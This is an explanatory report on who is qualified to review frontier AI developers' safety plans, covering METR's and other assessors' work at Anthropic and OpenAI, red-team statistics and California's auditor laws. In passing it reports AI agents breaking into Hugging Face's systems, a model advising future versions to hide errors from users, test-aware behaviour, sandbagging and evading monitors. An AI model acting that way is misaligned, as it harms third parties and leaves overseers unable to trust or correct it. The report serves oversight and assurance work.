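# Who is qualified to check AI developers' safety plans: the skills of verification bodies and how regulators test them

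## What verification bodies do and what it means to be qualified

A verification body is an organisation outside an AI developer that judges the developer's systems, its safety plans or its compliance with rules. Some are small nonprofits that specialise in testing AI models. Accounting firms, law firms and security consultancies do related work and could do more of it. Verification bodies mostly examine frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are among the most capable in existence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the best. Governments and the developers themselves increasingly look to verification bodies to judge whether a developer has the dangers of its systems under control, so it matters which bodies are qualified to do this and who can assess their qualifications.

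### What developers publish

Most of the checking starts from documents. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on the precautions it will take against catastrophic risks once a model has certain dangerous abilities. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025, and California now requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. Developers also publish system cards, which give the test results for a particular model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adds periodic risk reports. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these reports set out what its models can do, which safeguards are in place, how both bear on each threat model, and how much risk remains overall. A threat model is a specific account of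 who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what help from the AI system. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and covered three threat models, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to it.

An AI developer's safety plan includes an evaluation plan and a mitigation plan. Suppose a company's next model might help someone with an undergraduate biology degree make a dangerous virus. The evaluation plan states the danger, the test, and the result that would change the company's decision. Virologists will write 150 questions about laboratory procedure, and the model will get ten tries at each, with access to a search engine. If it scores as well as the median virologist, the company will not release it without extra safeguards. The mitigation plan describes those safeguards and the evidence that they work. The company will use a classifier,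 a second program that reads questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones, with exemptions for vetted researchers. Hired attackers have spent 400 hours trying to get forbidden answers past the classifier without success.

So far the company has chosen the test, run it, read the results and decided that it passed. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, an essay by someone from the assurance trade, uses the trade's term for this, "first-party attestation", which means a statement by management about its own system.

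### Testing, compliance and adequacy

An outsider could do three quite different jobs on the invented company's plans.

One is to test the model. The outsider might put the same 150 questions to it again, write better ones, or attack the classifier. Reruns often reveal coding mistakes, or scores that change a lot when the wording changes slightly, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of frontier developers. The hard skill is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools or further training. A careless tester gets a low score and mistakenly concludes that the model is weak. The Forum says few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

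In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether the company did what it promised. For example, the reviewer might check whether the model got ten tries at each question before release, or whether the classifier ran on all traffic. The cheapest version that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only a Big Four accounting firm. Fuller versions add an evaluation firm or subject experts, and turn the framework into a list of controls to check one by one. One failure of this kind was an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, which the company had not noticed earlier and disclosed in August 2026, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Finding such a gap probably depends more on patiently checking system records than on theory.

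The border with technical work is not clean, though. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page the lapses it found after its first year under the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, which anybody with a calendar could discover. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. An accountant could read the records of those tests and see nothing missing. (Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It is the company's own list, of course, and can hold only what the company noticed.)

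In an adequacy review, reviewers judge whether the plan would be good enough if the company followed it to the letter. They might ask why the plan uses the median virologist as a benchmark, when a novice might need far less help than a virologist could give. They might also ask whether answers to written questions predict what happens at a laboratory bench, and whether 400 hours of testing is enough when an attacker could spend months.

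In the spring of 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI taking over AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially before it could automate the work fully. The reviewers had found something the company failed to consider, rather than a botched test or a broken promise. The omission turned out to matter. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

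Of the three jobs, reviewing adequacy requires the most judgement, because nobody has agreed on what counts as adequate. Brundage and colleagues find that no set of criteria for auditing frontier systems is universally accepted or detailed enough. Anthropic wants developers to make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, but concedes in the same policy that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Testers can report a score and compliance reviewers can check the company against a text, but adequacy reviewers must also choose the standard, and two able reviewers may well choose different ones.

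The problem remains even when the criteria are written down as a checklist. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and the organisations behind them. One auditor complained that a firm could meet some criteria of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside a company, by doing either almost no work or an enormous amount.

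Buck questions whether one organisation should do all of this in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that separates generating facts from analysing evidence. Buck suspects that the two tasks need very different skills, sees little gain in having one organisation do both, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* treat them as one. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor answer for the whole audit and hire the specialists it lacks. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since those specialists can belong to a separate organisation. But the lead auditor must still be able to tell whether a specialist's report is any good. A regulator choosing among applicants should treat a good record in testing as rather weak evidence that a body can judge a plan.

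### Competence, independence and access

A review needs more than skilled auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 813* (2026), wrote that independent evaluation can uncover hidden risks only if auditors have expertise, independence, access and standards. Expertise, independence and access are easy to confuse because a review can fail if auditors lack any one of them.

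Competence is the ability to do the job well. Suppose the invented company's 150 questions are about facts in any microbiology textbook, a weakness the Frontier Model Forum tells reviewers of bioweapons tests to look for. A reviewer who has complete records and no ties to the company, but doesn't know biology, reruns the test, gets the same score and signs off. The score is accurate, but it is very weak evidence of whether the model could help a novice overcome the difficulties of growing a virus.

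A verification body is independent if it has no reason to bias its findings. A reader's comment under Buck's essay gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. According to the commenter, Andersen kept quiet about Enron's books because Enron was too big a client to lose. That simplifies a long story, but Andersen lacked neither accountants nor access to the books. A body can also depend on a developer for things other than payment. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, Scripps News reported, but AI companies give it access to models and computing credit to run them, so it may still need their goodwill.

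Access means being able to see the evidence a judgement depends on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on public evidence, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Buck recounts that some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then found the ratings less credible. Outsiders could not tell whether the mark was fair. METR (2025) had more access when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models. It received the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees.

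Even when a reviewer gets generous access, the public may not see everything it finds. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November 2026 findings. In a statement that ETV Bharat carried in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. The public has to rely more on the reviewer's competence when it can see less of the review.

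These qualities also conflict. Many frontier AI experts hold shares in frontier companies, so a strict independence rule could leave too few people who understand the subject. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their shares.

### Who checks the checker

A verification body that checks developers' safety claims must itself be checked. In most established industries, a regulator or an accreditation body does the checking. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

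Five words describe what an authority or a verification body may grant, and people often use them loosely.

| Term | What happens | What it tells you about skill | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A body supplies required information and goes on an official list | Possibly nothing: some registers involve a test of skill, others do not | A state register of AI auditors, as in California's plans |
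| Designation | A government decides that a body meets published criteria for a role | As much as the criteria do | Independent verification organisation (IVO), a status set out in the California bill SB 813 |
| Licensing | A government gives permission without which the body may not do the work, and can take it back | Depends on the entry test; the threat of withdrawal adds pressure afterwards | IVOs under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act |
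| Accreditation | A recognised accreditation body finds a certifier, inspector or laboratory competent for a stated kind of work | A good deal, within that kind of work, since competence is the thing under examination | Medical laboratories that the UK Accreditation Service has approved |
| Certification | A verification body states that a company, product or person meets a standard | Nothing about the skill of whoever issued the certificate | Anthropic's certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for information security |

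The terms "accreditation" and "certification" cause the most confusion. Groves and colleagues explain that a certifier vouches for a company, product or person, while an accreditor vouches for the certifier. A certificate from an unaccredited body may still be sound, but the reader has to take the issuer's skill on trust.

One scheme can also use several of these devices. Under the July 2026 version of California's SB 813, registered auditors would check AI systems against the minimum that state law requires. A smaller group, designated as IVOs, would judge whether a system goes well beyond that minimum. The first task is close to what was called compliance review above, and the second is close to adequacy review.

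### A person, a team and an organisation

It is not obvious what an authority should examine. The practitioners who spoke to Groves and colleagues named technical fluency, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of risk management as the core skills. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. The specialists must also be able to explain their work to each other. For example, an engineer cannot build a test of a legal duty until a lawyer explains, in terms the engineer can use, what the duty requires.

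Organisations such as BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify individual AI auditors. A certificate may well show that its holder knows the methods, but it is limited evidence that a verification body is qualified, because it cannot show that the holder's colleagues have the other expertise the body needs, such as virology.

A verification body needs sound procedures as well as a good team, because staff leave and people under deadline cut corners. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning fully enough for another auditor to repeat the work and verify the results. The Frontier Model Forum adds that assessors must show they can protect confidential material before they receive any. Under the July amendments to SB 813, the state would consider both whether an IVO employs or engages people with enough technical expertise and whether it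 can manage conflicts of interest. Technical expertise and good organisation can't substitute for each other. A firm with thorough records may have nobody who can see that a biology test is measuring the wrong thing, and an expert virologist working alone has nobody to catch a statistical error.

Much of the work on AI auditing has not yet addressed what qualifies an auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a survey of documents on the auditing of AI systems, reports that more than half of them did not specify who the auditor was supposed to be, whereas outside auditors in American aviation must complete training in their industry's quality standard.

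### Recognising expertise without having it

Governments use outside verification bodies partly because they do not have enough experts of their own. The same shortage can make it hard for them to judge which bodies are qualified.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813, which would have had a seven-member commission write the standards for AI auditors and the criteria for IVOs. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough about every field in which companies use AI. It represents businesses that might face the audits, and it wanted the bill changed, but the commission's planned membership tends to support its argument. One seat was for an academic with experience of research on AI safety, and others were for business, labour, civil society, accountancy and the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested more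 staff, or working groups that would draft standards for the commission to adopt. This would add expertise, though much of it would come from interested parties. The bill named AI auditors, IVOs and AI developers among those the commission should consult, so auditors and IVOs would help set the standards they had to meet.

The same problem arises in private arrangements. Anthropic's policy calls for an outside reviewer who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, has had the power to approve the choice, so the trustees have to tell whether a reviewer is an expert or only sounds like one.

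How easily a regulator with modest knowledge can test a verification body depends on the body's job. The regulator could give two testing bodies the same model and compare their findings, or plant a flaw and see who catches it. It could have a second compliance reviewer check the same records. But when a reviewer judges whether a safety plan is adequate, there is usually nothing to compare the judgment against. Catastrophes are rare and a bad plan can go undetected for years, so a reviewer who approves one may look as good as a reviewer who was right to approve a sound plan. METR's objection about the pace of AI research was unusual in that events tested it within the year.

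## The skills a review demands: outside assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 August 2026, three months after criticising Anthropic for overlooking a gradual speed-up, METR began an assessment using data from inside the company. The work lasted until 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, by how much, and whether anything was likely to hinder further acceleration. Eleven days after METR published its findings, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Most of the skills needed to review a frontier developer can be inferred from the records of what these reviewers did or agreed to do.

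### METR at Anthropic

METR asked for a great deal of sensitive data and got most of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks) for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within a pre-agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR thought they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D.

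The reviewers accepted a lot of help from the company under review. This was probably unavoidable, since an outsider can hardly know which internal records exist. But it means reviewers need enough experience of AI research to notice when a chart from helpful company staff leaves something out.

For its main measurement, METR tracked Anthropic's progress using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

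METR's overall conclusion was more cautious. It put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A wider range is reasonable because a confidence interval accounts only for noise in the scores, and the index itself may be misleading. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Infobae reports that METR also thought growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR measured for that early period, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of about 1.5 times rather than 1.9.

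METR estimated a higher speed-up than the 1.7 given in Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

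The speed-up was harder to explain than to measure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. For example, if a researcher writes code 12 times faster, but coding used to take up half of a project and waiting for experiments the other half, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

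METR had raised a similar problem in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a survey of how its staff used AI (METR, 2026). METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In November, METR gave the polls little weight even though they and the interviews were consistent with its own estimate. That is a fairly good sign of competence, since it is tempting to accept weaker evidence when it supports one's own view.

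METR's other November report reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the company had understated the acceleration. In August Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both that statement and METR's doubling could be true, because Anthropic was comparing research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's figure compares the autumn of 2026 with an earlier period. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the rise. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI makes the work about 1.7 times as fast. The company could also have been right in August and out of date by October. A reviewer has to sort out such differences of definition and date before accusing a company of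 getting a number wrong.

METR's reviewers were themselves uncertain. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it said it was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed data arrived. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

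METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The agreement allowed METR to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. McCandlish defended the cuts in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This argument is plausible, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. To judge it, a reviewer must know the research well enough to tell which details a competitor could use.

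Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 proposes that outside evaluators judge whether a developer's information is adequate and its analysis rigorous, examine its redactions, and say where they disagree with its key claims. METR's reviews already do much of this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the model Claude Opus 4.6, covered adequacy, rigour and the redactions in the public version. It found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. In the review of the February report, however, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence on which the report relied, so even an experienced reviewer may do only part of the job that Anthropic describes.

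### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements followed a serious failure in July 2026, when its autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the arrangement also supported its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

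Apollo, which specialises in deception by AI models, has the most fully specified task. It will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims from Apollo's announcement: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

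METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. Transluce will judge how good OpenAI's tests are and what they leave out. Goodfire will monitor and debug training with its tools for interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

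| Assessor | Question | Main material | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Code, training data, rewards, monitoring records and saved versions of models | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
| METR | Did misbehaviour arise in the largest training run that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed? | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, monitoring records | One training run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
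| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and what do they miss? | The tests and their results, safety documents, selected models | Six weeks at first; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model as it trains? | Internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI thus engaged four organisations for a single family of risks, those from models that do not do what their developers intend. None of the four has the job of checking whether a model could help somebody make a virus or attack a power grid. Other bodies usually do that work. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists SecureBio for biological risks, Pattern Labs for cyberattacks, METR for automated research, rogue replication and sabotage, and Apollo for covert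 and deceptive actions. OpenAI likewise describes separate assessments of its earlier model GPT-5 for long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking.

Companies seem to hire these bodies as specialists, and METR and Apollo have kept to much the same subjects from one model to the next. They may still be able to do other work. A company may split up the work because no small nonprofit has enough people to do it all, or because it doesn't want any single outsider to see everything. But a regulator that recognised one of these organisations as competent to review "AI safety" in general would be going well beyond the evidence.

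The largest omission is compliance review, which is not scientific work. So far, as thezvi notes, none of the four is set to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### The skills behind each step

A review begins with threat modelling, before anyone reads the records. Apollo's four claims, for example, cover a possible failure from its origin in training, through tests, to internal use and the chance of detection. A reviewer worried about theft of the model would ask for very different records. The choice of material limits which threats a review can find. In October, METR published a proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI at first agreed to a review of one training run. If some misbehaviour appears only when many agents work together on real tasks, even a perfect examination of that run could miss it.

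Apollo and METR also need skill in elicitation. Apollo has to judge whether the tests that found no subversion were strong enough to bring it out. This is harder than drawing out a model's ability to write code, because the model may recognise the test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, its assessment of Meta's model Muse Spark covered awareness of being tested and "sandbagging", which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Tests can also saturate, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated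 research. Someone then has to build harder tests or find another kind of evidence, as METR did with the index and the company's records.

Reading training records takes different expertise. UA.News also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A chemist or a lawyer could see from the text that this was bad. To find out why it happened, a reviewer would have to trace which attempts were rewarded, check whether concealment had scored better than honesty, and perhaps rerun the training with different rewards. The reviewer would need experience training models and enough engineering skill to search very large logs.

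The quantity of such records made the Hugging Face incident hard to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. He also said that the field lacked good ways of understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. This weakens the study, as Mother Jones argues, but the researchers could not have read everything themselves in six days, and they were candid about the agents'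 weaknesses. Future reviewers will probably delegate even more, so they will need to know how to supervise AI analysts, for example by checking a random sample of the agents' findings against the original logs.

Reviewers need security skills both to investigate incidents and to protect their own systems. In the Hugging Face case, investigators had to reconstruct an intrusion, which is ordinary work for a security specialist, although the intruder was unusual. Assessors must also secure their own systems because they handle unreleased models and may run dangerous tests on them. A tester can apparently cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. ITPro has carried a story tracing incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models.

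A capability test needs experts in the relevant field, such as biology or hacking, to write tasks that resemble the difficult parts of the real work and to grade the answers. Without a virologist, a tester may count a confident but useless laboratory protocol as a success, or miss the one correct detail in a clumsy answer. These experts and interpretability researchers, such as those at Goodfire, cannot do each other's work.

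Testing a safeguard is separate from testing the model behind it. METR did a "stress test" of OpenAI's monitoring before the November agreements, and METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader one. In such a test, the reviewer acts as an attacker and tries to do something forbidden without setting off the monitor. This takes persistence and cunning. The reviewer must also say what a run of failed attacks proves, a statistical question that is easy to get wrong.

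Someone must then combine the findings and judge the argument as a whole. Apollo's four claims depend on one another. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use, the finding is of little use unless monitoring would have caught such attempts, so the third claim needs support from the fourth. Transluce will receive documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It will have to judge whether the tests support the company's conclusions. METR's objection about a gradual speed-up came from the same kind of reading. This skill is closer to a good judge's or referee's than to an engineer's, but here it also requires some technical knowledge.

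The remaining skills are those of an auditor. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The team must therefore record who said what, look for documents that confirm it, and track which evidence supports each conclusion. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and an assessor needs good notes to tell whether a request is meant to protect confidential material or hide an unfavourable finding.

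Interviewing is also an audit skill, but the terms of a review can limit its use. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. She complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for assessors who work inside a company, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Even a skilled interviewer may miss a problem if the person who knows about it isn't on that list, because an assessor who has never heard of the problem has no reason to ask for that person.

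Brundage and colleagues set out requirements for judging these reviews, including a lead auditor, repeatable records, and deep and secure access to non-public information. They also define four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR had deep access at Anthropic, but only for eleven weeks, and it relied on data that the company's staff had gathered. At the highest level, an auditor would have to check where such data came from before accepting it. That would take something like the skills of a forensic investigator, which none of the four OpenAI agreements clearly requires.

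### What 200 failed attacks prove

The invented company's hired attackers spent 400 hours on its classifier without success. Suppose, using made-up figures for illustration, that they made 200 separate attempts, all of which failed, and the company concludes that its safeguard works.

If attacks succeed at a true rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A statistician can work out the highest *p* that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. For 200 attempts, solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.015. The company can therefore rule out success rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1.5%, someone who makes 50 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

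To rule out a success rate of 0.1%, the company would need 2,995 attempts without a success, because 0.999ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995. At two hours per attempt, as before, this is about three years of full-time work for one person. If one attack succeeds, the company would need roughly 4,700 attempts. When no attack succeeds, reviewers can closely approximate the bound in their heads by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

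Most people could do the arithmetic without a specialist. The specialist's job is to judge whether the formula applies, starting with who made the attempts, because the bound holds only for attackers like those in the test. Suppose that one real attacker in 50 is an expert who succeeds half the time, and the other 49 never succeed. The overall success rate is 1%. If the company hired only people like the 49, every attempt would fail whether they made 200 or 20,000, so more testing would not reveal the risk from experts.

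The attempts may not be independent either. Perhaps ten attackers each had one idea and tried it in 20 wordings. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has effectively run only ten trials, and ten failed attacks are consistent with a success rate as high as about 26%. A reviewer would want to see the attempts and group them by method before accepting the number 200.

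Reviewers also need to check elicitation, meaning how well the attackers prompted the model. An attack that gets past the classifier can still count as a failure if the model gives a poor answer, and the answer may be poor only because the attacker prompted it badly. A more skilled user, or a stronger model behind the same classifier, would turn that failure into a success. The reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts got past the classifier, regardless of answer quality, and who graded the answers. If nobody on the team knew virology, the company may not know how many of its 200 attempts succeeded.

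Most companies use several safeguards, which adds an assumption about how much their failures overlap. Say that the invented company adds a monitor, which reviews conversations afterwards and closes suspicious accounts, and that the classifier and the monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the combined miss rate is still 10%. The rate could also be anywhere in between, or below 1% if each happens to catch what the other misses. It depends on how often the monitor misses attacks that have already beaten the classifier. If that happens 40% of the time, the combined rate is 4%.

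A competent reviewer can test whether two safeguards fail on the same attacks by collecting the attacks that got past the first and running them against the second. There is often reason to expect overlap. Two programs trained on similar examples may fail on the same unusual wording, and an attack written in an obscure language may confuse both. Apollo faces a version of this problem at OpenAI. A model that could tell when it was being watched might behave well in tests and also keep its intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read. The tests and the monitors would then fail together, so reassuring results from both would be little better evidence of safety than a reassuring result from one.

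### Who chose the assessors

No regulator tested the competence of METR, Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire before the assessments began. Anthropic invited METR, and OpenAI selected its four assessors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of their teams too. Thezvi calls the four credible, and several have long records. But the companies had no published test of skill to apply, and they have not explained how they compared these organisations with others.

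A company that wants a useful review has good reason to choose able people, but it also has reason to avoid those most likely to find something embarrassing. An outsider who sees only the final choice cannot easily tell which motive decided it. Goodfire's position is especially awkward. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and describes its new role as much like contract work. Goodfire may be the best choice for studying the inside of a model, and OpenAI's interest in buying it, if the report is right, suggests that OpenAI thinks highly of its skills. But that interest is also a reason to question Goodfire's independence from OpenAI.

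A little of the evidence for METR's skill comes from work that did not depend on a company choosing it as an assessor. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out with no company involvement, so readers need not wonder whether the developer picked a friendly assessor. However, these evaluations are evidence only of skill in testing models. METR needed an invitation to study Anthropic's training records and OpenAI's monitors.

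## California's 2026 laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on third-party AI assessors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert bodies as independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from selling certain audits. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, no other American state had regulated who may audit AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not simply "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. However, neither law requires frontier developers to hire an assessor, so they can still assess themselves. A separate law does require child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes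 Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, so registered auditors should have some legally required work.

The Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, will run both schemes. The legislature gave it until January 2028 to write the rules for IVOs and until January 2029 to open the auditor register. Nine days after signing, Newsom moved both deadlines earlier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to open the register by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts on 1 January 2029, so registration will be voluntary for the first thirteen months.

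In both laws, a "covered AI audit" is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California law requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, so if it hires a firm to check whether it does, that check is a covered audit. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research probably was not. From 2029, an accountant who checks a developer's compliance records will therefore have to register, while METR and Apollo may be able to continue their work without registering.

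### What an IVO must show

An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, information that addresses the agency's criteria, and any documents the agency needs to check that the application is accurate. SB 813 lets the agency set the criteria but requires it to consider at least these four: whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment; whether it employs or otherwise engages people with "sufficient technical expertise"; whether it manages its conflicts of interest; and whether it is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it. The company may pay the IVO at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

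The two criteria that concern competence are both vague. SB 813 does not define "sufficient". An applicant might meet the requirement to identify its metrics and methods just by listing them, or the agency might require it to explain why those methods suit the risk, which would test its judgement much better. All four criteria also refer to a system "in operation", whereas a developer's evaluation plan mostly concerns a model it has not yet released. The agency could count use inside the company as operation, but it would be harder to count a training run, such as the OpenAI one that METR studied.

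The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must cover failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Officials can establish most of these from records, but incompetence is harder to detect when an IVO keeps complete files.

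An IVO's annual report must summarise its standards and methods and describe any changes to its governance, its funding or the information in its application. The legislature will therefore learn which methods an IVO uses, but not what it found with them or whether its findings later turned out to be wrong. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-related material, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

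If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court can take the audit into account and still find the developer negligent. An audit could even hurt the developer if it described a weakness that the company then ignored, because the injured person's lawyer would presumably want the jury to see the report.

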